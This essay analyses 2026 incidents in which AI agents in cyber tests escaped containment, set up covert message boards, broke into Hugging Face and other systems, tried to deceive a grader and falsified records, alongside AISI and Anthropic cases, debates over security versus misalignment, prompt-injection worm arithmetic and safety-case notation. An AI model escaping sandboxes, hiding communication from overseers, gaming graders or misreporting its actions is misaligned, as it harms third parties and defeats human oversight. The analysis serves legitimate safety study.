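METR's researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, do much of the reading. They write that they can't rule out that it misled them, so part of the investigation rests on an openly stated baseline assumption that the model was honest. The figure of 1,200 is probably sound, because a simple text search for use of the board returned 1,196 transcripts. Claims about why the agents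 acted as they did depend more on the model's reading.

### A safe way out

OpenAI's first assumption was that the package service was a safe exception to the rule against outside contact. Many tasks need extra software, and OpenAI explains that the internal service let agents install it with less direct external access than if each sandbox had contacted public sites.

This assumption can mean either that the service has no flaw that leads to the internet, or that no agent will find such a flaw. The first claim was false before any agent looked, because the flaws were already in the software. The second may well have been true of earlier models, but it was false by 26 May, less than three weeks after the first known attempt had failed.

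The July repair relied on the same assumption in a weaker form. Staff blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, restricted what agents could request, and brought the rebuilt service online. The first runs that METR examined started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Agents reached an outside website about three hours later, at 00:06, and then exploited a different, previously unknown flaw in the service.

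If staff had assumed that a capable agent would find another flaw, the same facts would have been a reason to remove the service from these tests, as OpenAI did after 20 July. Removing it makes some tasks harder to run, which helps explain why OpenAI tried repairing it first.

### Separate sandboxes, one shared service

Each agent had its own sandbox, and METR writes that the agents "were meant to be fully isolated from one another". But they all used the same package service, and before the rebuild many used the same login. An agent could leave a note for another without exploiting a flaw, because the service was not designed to hide one user's activity from other users. The assumption that the agents were isolated was false from the start, and anyone who drew a diagram of the environment could have seen that they shared a service.

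During the rebuild, OpenAI wiped the notes and stopped giving new runs the shared login. The agents then found a way to leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages.

The rebuild also couldn't remove what the research model had learned, so a clean service didn't restore the conditions of April. According to OpenAI, the model's training had overlapped with the period when agents were using the earlier board. In rare cases, agents in training had shared information through improvised channels, and training had reinforced this. OpenAI thinks this probably made a message board a more obvious idea to the agents in July.

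Communication changed what the agents could do. Normally an agent can't learn how its work is graded, because its run ends when it submits an answer. On the board, some agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own task, so that others could learn about the grading. One agent acted as coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments.

It also made the agents' behaviour far from independent. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. After one agent showed how to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, participation rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent. Testing one agent on its own would have predicted this poorly, however often OpenAI repeated the test.

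### Noticing without stopping

OpenAI also assumed that someone would notice unusual behaviour and act on it. It did notice such behaviour at least three times before the attack on Hugging Face (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

On 27 June, responders discovered that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

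OpenAI doesn't explain the advice of 27 June. One likely reason for it is that an agent scanning a network during a hacking test looks much like an agent doing the test. Staff who assume the activity is contained would take an alert only as a sign that the test is running, while staff who assume the system is compromised would treat the same alert as evidence of an intruder.

Hugging Face announced its break-in before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that led OpenAI to discover its involvement came two days later, eight days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

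OpenAI says the monitor it now uses, which examines models' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this judgment after learning what to look for, and a page would not have helped if the person who answered it had let the run continue.

OpenAI has addressed that problem more directly with a new rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The alert of 27 June was accurate, so under this rule staff should have paused the run. Speed also matters because the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

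### A grader that did not exist

The fourth assumption was that the model being tested would not target the grader. OpenAI knew that models cheat, and its report describes "reward hacking", in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, as a long-standing problem in all leading language models. OpenAI seems to have assumed that cheating would spoil a score, perhaps because an agent looked up an answer, but would not harm another company. This is a guess, because OpenAI never states it.

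According to METR, the agents worked out how to produce the flags within hours of starting the main board, and they could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended weakness. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this grader, although OpenAI had not set up any such check.

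The agents tried to replace their assigned target programs with easier ones, interfere with the scoring, and falsify the records of their own actions. At least 96 of the transcripts METR reviewed, about 7 percent, contain falsified records, and these falsifications all appear to have been small tests.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR used analysis agents to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, and tagged 97 as seeking information about the grader or access to it, and 89 as seeking a solution or examples of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The tags overlap, and METR had no time to check them in detail. But many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, which gives METR's reading some further support.

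The substitution check therefore applies to the agents' own assumptions. If the agents had known that nobody would read their transcripts, they would have had much less reason to attack Hugging Face, even with the same sandbox, model and flaws. They would still have cheated, but they could have done so by submitting the flag.

Another unstated assumption was that the agents could complete their tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. These accounted for 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way. Both figures could be right, because if the method isn't checked, an agent could get the correct answer to an "impossible" task through some other weakness.

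Training had made matters worse. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to access the original, copied it, and received the reward. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the research model. It also found, in preliminary experiments, that agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. The chance of an attempt in the formula for expected escapes therefore depended heavily on how OpenAI had trained the model and set up the test, and was not a fixed property of the model.

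### Which assumptions expired

The four assumptions failed in different ways.

| Assumption | When it became false | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| The package service is a safe route | The flaws were there from the start, but mattered only once agents could find them | Attacking the service with each new model |
| Separate agents can't affect one another | From the start | Reading the design |
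| Someone will notice and act | By late May at the latest | A drill with a realistic alert |
| Agents won't go after the grader | Gradually, as training rewarded cheating and models became more able | Reviewing training runs for cheating |

OpenAI writes that its controls balanced security and usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". That is a reasonable defence of the first assumption. It is a weaker defence of the second, because the shared service was part of the design regardless of how anyone understood the threat. It hardly justifies the decision to resume tests on 7 July, because agents had already broken into the service and taken it offline by then.

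The distinction also affects how often a developer should test an assumption. One careful audit can find an assumption that was false from the start. But an assumption that stops being true as models improve can pass that audit and fail a few months later, so the developer has to test it again for each new model.

### The UK institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet.

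In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and made up several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

Ten runs in 122 is 8 percent, but the average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions |
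|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The five others | 44 | 0 |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same nine runs out of 43 for Mythos 5. These nine runs were not independent. One agent took most of the 19 actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and files that it had left in public. As at OpenAI, the runs had a shared place to leave things, but here it was the open internet.

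AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox or tried to. The baseline assumption of containment was true in the narrow sense that the barrier around AISI's own systems held. But AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools, and a barrier doesn't stop traffic it is built to let through. The incident would count as a success if the only test were whether the sandbox held.

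AISI relied on baseline assumptions that no longer held. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit what they did online, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training (training meant to make them behave as their developers intend) needed such instructions. It had also judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and it says with unusual directness that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

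In some runs, faulty instructions for the exercise also led the agent to think it had no permitted way to succeed. As with ExploitGym, that probably encouraged it to look elsewhere. It can't be the whole explanation, because an agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

AISI responded better than OpenAI to what it noticed. It ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert on 28 July. But the behaviour had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor to watch the exercise as it ran.

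### Mistakes at Anthropic

In four incidents at Anthropic, the containment assumption was false before the agent did anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that an outside partner built the tests and that Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the internet, and it then gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

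The assumption that "there is no internet access" was false regardless of how capable the model was, though a less capable model might have done less with the connection. Someone could have checked the assumption by trying to load a web page.

Claude was given the same false premise as the staff, but it also encountered evidence against that premise. Anthropic reports that the model tended to disregard or misread signs that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. If an agent would be more careful with systems it believed were real, telling it that nothing is real can therefore remove a safeguard.

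Anthropic's search for such cases also depended on an assumption about which tests might have given Claude internet access. It first examined about 141,000 transcripts from those tests and found three incidents. That search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

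Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and worked around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the four earlier incidents.

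These cases are less dramatic than the Hugging Face attack, but they may be better evidence about ordinary use, since some arose in the company's internal work and not in hacking tests. An agent with access to a site can have a poor reason for submitting a form it should have left alone, and it can do so without breaking out of containment.

### How likely, and how bad

Anthropic has tried both to make such failures less likely and to limit the damage from any that still occur. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, describes a classifier that monitors for agents trying to escape a test environment. The classifier lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds by blocking the action before it runs, ending the task and alerting a person. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut live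 web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings, which limits what an agent can reach if the classifier misses an attempt.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that agents make 1,000 attempts to misuse outside systems and the classifier stops 99 percent of them. The ten attempts that get through can all affect strangers if the agents have a live connection, but otherwise the agents still have to find another way out. The classifier's score is the same in both cases, so a reader who sees only that score can't tell how much harm to expect.

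Anthropic drew a similar distinction when it reviewed its recent tests of unreleased models. It looked separately for escapes, in which a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox, and for mistakes in how staff had set up the sandbox. It found no escapes from its own sandbox tooling. Models had made use of set-up mistakes, but none of these led to a break-in outside the sandbox. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the server case reported in October, because the later report also covered internal use.

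OpenAI's plan also relies on limiting damage. OpenAI says its new research environment is meant to leave an agent few or no ways out even if it has taken over a machine or a whole group of machines. The new baseline assumption is that any part of the system could be compromised, whereas the old design assumed the package service would stay secure.

Cutting live web access limits the damage to third parties only if the connection is really off. In the four earlier incidents, Anthropic's staff wrongly believed it was. The new classifier partly addresses this risk because it also raises an alarm when a model unexpectedly gets internet access.

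## The dispute over the incident: poor security or misaligned agents?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 because their test environment had security holes and the agents went looking for them. Most writers on the incident accept both causes but disagree about which one matters. Security engineers mostly blame the environment, while alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, mostly blame what the agents were trying to do. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call this polarisation counterproductive and defend a position in between.

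### A badly built test environment

The security engineer Marius Horatau gives the case against the environment. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI was running models trained to find and exploit software flaws, so it should have treated anything they ran as hostile code.
2. Engineers who handle hostile code, such as the makers of web browsers, assume that the sandbox will eventually fail. They add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage when it does.
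3. OpenAI instead believed its environment was isolated, and placed inside it a service that every agent could write to and that could reach the internet.
4. The usual further barriers would have stopped the agents or exposed them early.
5. The incident was therefore a failure of security operations, and most of what looks like a new AI capability came from the model and its environment together.

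The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. One way to test that premise is to look at what the agents needed at each step, according to OpenAI's technical report and Horatau's reading of it.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents gained | What they used |
|---|---|---|
| May | A message board | The login OpenAI gave them for installing packages |
| 26 June | Administrator rights over the package service | A previously unknown flaw: the service accepted a forged token with an invalid signature and returned a valid one |
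| 8 July | Access to the internet | Another previously unknown flaw in the service |
| 10 July | 14 Hugging Face users' credentials | A public dataset that contained them |
| 19 July | Control of a machine underneath the package service | A publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel |
| 19 July | Administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own clusters | Key material and code left over from the earlier break-in, which anyone in the environment could read |

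Four of the six steps did not require a previously unknown flaw. The last is the most embarrassing, because OpenAI's clean-up had left behind what an agent needed to repeat the compromise. The cryptographer Matthew Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July without patching a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), Green says he is mostly assessing other people's arguments, but he sides with the engineers on this point.

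Nobody could have patched the two unknown flaws in advance, but Horatau's second premise requires only a design that still holds when one component breaks. OpenAI describes an episode on 9 July that supports him. Two agents independently took over the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. This second barrier held until the agent went round it through the package service.

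A second episode fits his argument less well. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated experiment went online through a web cache that OpenAI provided for controlled browsing. They found six exposed Hugging Face tokens, used them to create a repository there, and set up a small program to relay their web traffic. OpenAI has found no connection with the July break-in. Closing the hole in the package service wouldn't have prevented the May episode, because these agents used a connection that OpenAI intended them to have. The claim that known practice would have held is therefore plausible only if known practice includes tight limits on what agents do with the access they are given.

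Thomas Ptacek, another security researcher, goes further in a comment that Willison (2026) quotes. He says an open-weights model from 2025, with penetration-testing software built around it, could have made this kind of escape. He thinks the incident surprised people only because "you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes".

That is a trusted baseline about a company, and others have admitted they shared it. The developer Martin Alderson writes in *AI safety vs security* that he had expected trouble from users' badly configured sandboxes, not from the leading labs. Kapoor and Narayanan say they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

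But Ptacek's claim is about what models can do. Penetration-testing software directs a model to break into a chosen target. OpenAI had told its agents to attack a test program, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Even if last year's model could have done the same under instruction, that wouldn't explain why these agents did it on their own.

### A "losing battle"

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three outside investigators, thinks the undirected part is the important one. Sabin (2026), in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, reports her argument, which has these steps:

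1. The agents left their sandboxes because of what they wanted to achieve, which included finding out how they would be scored and manipulating the scoring.
2. In six months agents will be much more capable, and unless something changes they will have the same motivations.
3. More capable agents with these motivations will find holes that their developers missed.
4. A developer who concentrates solely on securing test environments is therefore fighting a "losing battle", and the field also needs models that are not motivated to cheat.

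"Solely" matters here. Cotra doesn't say that hardening is useless, and someone who answers her by listing OpenAI's security mistakes has not contradicted her.

The evidence for her first premise is METR's finding that the agents kept trying to fool a grader for days after they had a working cheat. Cotra compares them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can replace it. Green mentions that the agents also used stolen credentials to search Hugging Face's internal Slack messages for their own evaluation and grader. A hole in the package service explains how they could do this, but not why they continued once they had a working cheat.

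A security engineer can reply that OpenAI made the agents this way, since it trained the research model to be persistent and then gave it tasks that may have been impossible. On this view, the "motivation" was another badly chosen setting. That is probably right, but accepting it means conceding Cotra's point, because fixing that setting requires different training rather than a better sandbox.

Her second and third premises are forecasts, and one later event seems to support them. Green reports that in late September, two months after the break-in, OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model because an agent had used DNS to reach a chatbot on the internet. DNS is the system that turns names such as example.com into network addresses, and many otherwise closed networks still let its traffic through. So an agent had found another way out after OpenAI had promised to harden its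 research systems.

But people have smuggled data through DNS for decades, and a careful network engineer would have thought of it. Horatau could cite the same event as another failure to apply known practice. To decide between the two views, we would need an escape from an environment that competent outsiders had already judged well built.

### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects depend heavily on how institutions adopt it. Their essay on the incidents runs to more than 13,000 words and relies on the idea of AI control. They use the term for the security of AI agents, meaning methods that keep an agent from doing harm whether or not its aims are good. Their argument can be set out like this:

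1. Known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI didn't use them adequately.
2. Those methods will not be enough for more capable agents unless people invest in better ones.
3. Alignment alone is not enough to prevent such incidents.
4. At present, extra investment in control is likely to do more good than extra investment in alignment.
5. Companies should therefore be liable for what their agents do, and money and effort should go into control research, into turning existing research into usable tools, and into organisational changes that get companies to adopt them.

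In their first premise, Kapoor and Narayanan agree with Horatau about July. In their second, they agree with Cotra that the adversary is growing, and they explicitly say that 30-year-old security methods won't be enough. But they disagree with her about the remedy, and are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with capabilities, given the right investments and policies.

The fourth premise is the weakest. They infer it from the neglect of control inside the companies, which didn't use the techniques they had. That neglect suggests a little more effort on control would be worthwhile, but it mostly supports getting companies to adopt existing techniques and is weaker evidence for researching new ones. Alignment had been neglected in a similar way. OpenAI rewarded a model in training for copying software it was supposed to recreate, and stopping that sort of reward may also take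 little effort. The incident shows easy gains on both sides, so we can't tell from it which side has more.

They also reject what they see as the safety community's assumption that rogue agents are catastrophic in themselves and that an endless list of risks follows from them. They prefer to name specific dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological risks, and build defences against each. Cotra's argument, as Sabin reports it, doesn't depend on that assumption, because an agent that breaks into companies to raise its test score is a problem even if it never does anything worse.

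### The objection to "cheating" and "hacking"

The journalist Eoin Higgins thinks much of the discussion went wrong in its choice of words. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that the agents were neither "cheating" nor "hacking". His case, put as strongly as possible, is this:

1. The agents followed a logical path towards the goal they had been given, within limits that people had set.
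2. Either those limits permitted access to Hugging Face, or people had designed them badly.
3. In both cases, the decisions that explain the incident are human decisions.
4. "Cheating" and "hacking" direct attention away from those decisions and towards the power of the agents, which is how AI companies like to present their products.
5. Commentators should therefore avoid the words until the facts are in.

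He has a fair example of the fourth premise. At the Black Hat conference in August, OpenAI's Michael Dalton called the incident a "watershed moment for computer security", which makes it sound more important than saying that all the agents were given the same login.

The second premise is also fair, but it supports less than Higgins suggests. A badly designed limit on OpenAI's side did not amount to permission from Hugging Face. We can test his objection by banning the words "hacking" and "cheating", as Chalmers recommends. Instead of "hacking", we can say "Agents ran code on Hugging Face's machines without its consent". Instead of "cheating", we can say "Agents altered records that they expected a grader to read". Higgins could accept both sentences and still blame OpenAI for everything, which means much of this dispute is about which words to use.

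Part of the dispute is factual. Higgins writes that the agents were coordinating with each other as instructed, but OpenAI calls their communication unexpected, and METR calls the message board unsanctioned. After OpenAI took the board offline, agents also built a new one, encoding messages in folder names. Software that was only following an instruction to coordinate would hardly have needed to do that.

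His complaint about the evidence is stronger. METR's investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, or how good OpenAI's own inquiry was. Investigators who study only how the agents behaved will explain the incident by that behaviour. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report blames OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asks for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a crash. OpenAI's technical report does discuss the safeguards in detail, but it is a self-assessment.

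Someone can reject the word "rogue" without thinking the incidents were minor. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is good for headlines. He still finds it worrying that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as another message board. The agents created an account there whose name looked identical to the administrator's, with one Latin letter replaced by a Cyrillic lookalike.

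Cotra's claim about "motivations" can also be restated as a prediction that models trained this way will again look for ways to interfere with their scoring when placed in a new environment. Researchers can test that prediction without deciding whether a model wants anything.

### What each reading takes for granted

The four positions start from different baselines.

| | The adversary | Software flaws | The agent's motives |
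|---|---|---|---|
| Horatau | Hostile from the start | Some are always unknown, so the design must survive them | Taken as given |
| Cotra | Grows quickly | A better agent finds ones that developers missed | Can change, and must |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Grows, but control can keep pace | Known methods were enough in July and won't stay enough | Can improve, but not reliably enough to depend on |
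| Higgins | A tool inside limits set by people | The result of human decisions | The wrong thing to ask about |

If the agents had been indifferent to their scores, but the package service, the shared login and the unpatched kernel had stayed the same, the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened. Horatau would still say, correctly, that OpenAI had built a bad environment for dangerous models, but Cotra would have little left to object to.

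If the agents' motives had been the same but several barriers had held, Hugging Face would again have been safe. That would satisfy Horatau but not Cotra, because hundreds of agents would still have spent days trying to deceive a grader, even though they reached no one outside.

Horatau is judging the environment and Cotra is judging the agents, so both can be correct about July. Each verdict would still hold if the fault the other identifies were fixed. Asking whether the cause was poor security or misalignment forces a choice between two faults, although fixing either one would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI did not make that choice in its report, which has one chapter of lessons for security, another for alignment, and a plan of action that covers both.

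The remaining disagreement is about what happens as agents become more capable. Cotra expects barriers to fail unless the agents' motives change, while Kapoor and Narayanan think well-funded control has a good chance of keeping up. If agents stayed as capable as they were in July, a developer could keep closing holes until such agents found no more. Security would then no longer be the losing battle Cotra describes, and Kapoor and Narayanan could drop their call for new control methods and keep only the part about adoption. Horatau's verdict on July would be the same either way, because it doesn't depend on what happens later. The disagreement is about facts, so redefining "security" won't resolve it. It is narrower than it sounds, because "control" covers more than hardening a sandbox, but it affects where additional funding should go.

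### Can barriers keep up?

A test by the security company Trail of Bits gives some evidence on whether an AI agent can break out of a virtual machine (VM), software that imitates a separate computer and that many people use as a sandbox. GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from off-the-shelf VMs often enough to convince the tester that it could. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, writes that containing an agent this way "won't work."

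The result weakens the assumption that agents are contained more than it weakens Horatau's argument. One reader objects under Schneier's post that VMs "are not and never were sandboxes", which repeats Horatau's argument that people used the wrong tool. Another reader quotes the tester on Firecracker, a VM system built with few features to give attackers less to target. The agent could freeze the whole machine on Firecracker by using kernel flaws already fixed in newer versions. It did not escape in the time it had, but the tester thinks it might have with more.

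So the choice of barrier made a large difference with the same agent, as security engineers would expect. Cotra and her critics disagree about whether the better barrier will also hold against next year's agent. One test can't show that, but repeating it on Firecracker with each new model would.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an agent must get past three independent barriers and that each fails in 1 attempt in 100. All three fail together in 1 attempt in a million. If a later agent is ten times as likely to beat each barrier, all three fail together in 1 attempt in 1,000. That is still far better than a single barrier, which would now fail in 1 attempt in 10, but the risk has grown a thousandfold. The developer would need six of these barriers, instead of three, to get the risk back to 1 in a million.

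Extra barriers help only if they fail independently, and OpenAI's did not, because the package service offered a way around several of them. Adding barriers also stops working once an agent gets past each one nearly every time, and then the barriers have to be improved.

Defences can improve, because defenders can use the same models to find flaws before anyone else does. According to another comment on Schneier's post, a maintainer of QEMU, one of the programs involved in the VM test, responded to a bug report with a patch and said the faulty feature existed only for Windows XP and 2003 and should be retired. Removing old features like this one leaves even a very capable agent less to attack. Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that better agents will upset the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity, but they don't claim to know.

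### Influence without escape

The arguments so far rest on the assumption that the danger is an agent escaping its sandbox. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes a danger that requires no escape. OpenAI's agents ran in sandboxes isolated from each other, yet they left each other instructions in the shared package service, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green asks readers to imagine e-mail, Slack and shared documents in place of the package service, and personal assistants belonging to different people in place of the test runs. That system would have what a computer worm needs, a message that hijacks an agent and an agent that carries the message to the next one.

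Green says OpenAI's alignment group has shown that models will pass on such self-copying instructions, though he has seen no case in the wild.

Whether a worm of this kind spreads depends on how many agents each hijacked agent writes to, multiplied by the chance that a recipient obeys. OpenAI measured a 3.77 percent failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on indirect prompt injection. At that rate, a hijacked agent that writes to 20 new agents hijacks about 0.75 of them on average, and the outbreak dies out after reaching about four agents in total. With 50 recipients, the average is about 1.9, and the outbreak grows. The real rate could be much higher, since the 3.77 percent is an average over many attacks and a worm would reuse one that has already worked.

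Every sandbox in this example can work perfectly, because the agents only read and send messages, which is their job. Stronger sandboxes would therefore not help much, and a developer's report that no agent has ever escaped is not evidence that this risk is low. The German wiki shows that the shared place needn't belong to the developer. OpenAI removed the package service for these tests, which closes one meeting place, but agents can also meet on any public page they can edit.

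The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body, proposes a second kind of limit. It distinguishes whether an agent can reach a resource from what the agent may do there. In its example, an agent at a gym had permissions that specified which part of the booking system it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. A sandbox limits only what an agent can reach. For Green's worm, a limit on actions might let an assistant answer the person who wrote to it but not write to everyone in the address book. The arithmetic shows that reducing the number of recipients can be enough to stop an outbreak, even if models remain just as easy to fool.

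However, agents are being given broader permissions, even though a sandbox with nothing useful inside it would be easy to defend. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It says that training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing. Anthropic accepts this because refusing to deploy capable agents now means giving up a lot.

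### Can the motives be changed?

Cotra's remedy works only if developers can change what agents pursue, and can tell that they have done so.

Some evidence suggests that developers can change this behavior. OpenAI's agents were far less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers use. METR also found an agent that read about the plan on the message board, judged it malicious and declined to take part. One refusal among about 1,200 users of the board is limited evidence, but it shows that the environment did not force every agent to take part. The obstacle is that developers want some of the traits involved. OpenAI writes that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment, and customers who pay for an agent to finish hard tasks need it to be persistent.

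Telling whether the change has worked may be the harder part. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. If that continues, developers will find it harder to check a model's aims by reading its reasoning. Control will also weaken, because it relies partly on monitors that read the reasoning. Both Cotra's remedy and Kapoor and Narayanan's would become less effective, so the finding isn't a reason to prefer either.

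The incident counts against one of Kapoor and Narayanan's reassurances. They argue that the recent incidents support their expectation of gradual change, since rogue behaviour became widely known while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. But known incidents are only those that somebody noticed, so an agent that hid its traces well would not be among them. Outside researchers were still finding new traces of OpenAI's agents on public websites in September, and Moody notes that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki for months without disclosing it.

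### Does a research exemption cover a test that gets out?

European regulators may have to decide part of this dispute. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act covers such tests, The Next Web reported in October.

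The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, but it still covers "testing in real world conditions". It defines that phrase as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is outside the laboratory, but nobody at OpenAI intended a trial on Hugging Face. A company can therefore argue that its test was laboratory work that went wrong, and its opponents can answer that the test stopped being laboratory work once the agent got out.

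The exemption makes sense under a contained baseline, because a test that stays contained affects nobody outside it. Without that baseline, the reason for the exemption disappears, though its wording may still apply. Other laws, including those against breaking into computers, would apply even if the exemption did. The exemption also might not cover every agent. Most of the agents ran on a research model that had never been on the market, but the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling that model in Europe in July, the exemption would be hard to claim for those agents.

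## How safety cases record assumptions, and which ones they miss

A threat model like OpenClaw's lists what a design protects and what it assumes. A safety case must also include an argument, based on evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical systems later adopted the practice, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

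The safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). Because safety cases can be this long, engineers often draw the argument as a diagram that shows which claims depend on what.

### Two notations

The most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers, publishes the standard. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines six elements:

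| Element | What the author puts in it |
|---|---|
| Goal | A claim |
| Strategy | How a goal follows from the goals beneath it |
| Solution | A reference to evidence, such as a test report |
| Context | Information needed to interpret a claim, such as a definition |
| Assumption | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | The reason for making a claim or choosing a strategy |

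Two kinds of arrow join the elements of a safety case diagram. A "supported by" arrow runs from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, or from a strategy to a goal. An "in context of" arrow runs from a goal or a strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. The arrows must not form a loop, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly.

An assumption applies to the whole argument beneath the goal or strategy it is attached to, and the author doesn't repeat it lower down. Someone who starts reading a long case in the middle therefore has to look further up to find the assumptions behind that part.

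The other main notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Claims are statements that are true or false, evidence is the material that backs them, and each argument explains why some evidence or some smaller claims establish a larger claim. Authors build arguments from five standard blocks:

- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent.
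- Concretion makes a vague term precise.
- Calculation works out one value from others.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the evidence for it.

Each block can carry a side claim (also called a side condition), which states what must be true for that step to work. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a developer that has successfully tested an emergency procedure for taking down a dangerous AI system. The side claim is that the test represented real conditions. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) also uses a side claim to record the assumption behind a substitution.

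In CAE, an assumption is a claim asserted as true without justification, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want safety case authors to go further and support side claims with evidence, as they would any other claim. They suggest using a placeholder that reads "something missing here" until the evidence is available. A GSN author can do much the same by turning an assumption into a goal and supporting it, but doesn't have to.

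Authors don't always write down the side claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) often omits them from its outlines to save space, though it notes that a real case would need them. An engineer who learns CAE from such outlines will see few of the assumptions that connect claims to evidence.

### A safety case for a coding agent

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to fix bugs in its booking website. The agent sometimes needs real customer records to reproduce a bug. It works in a sandbox with a firewall, gets software through a package service, and submits its changes to a public code repository. This is a small GSN case for it, with invented test results:

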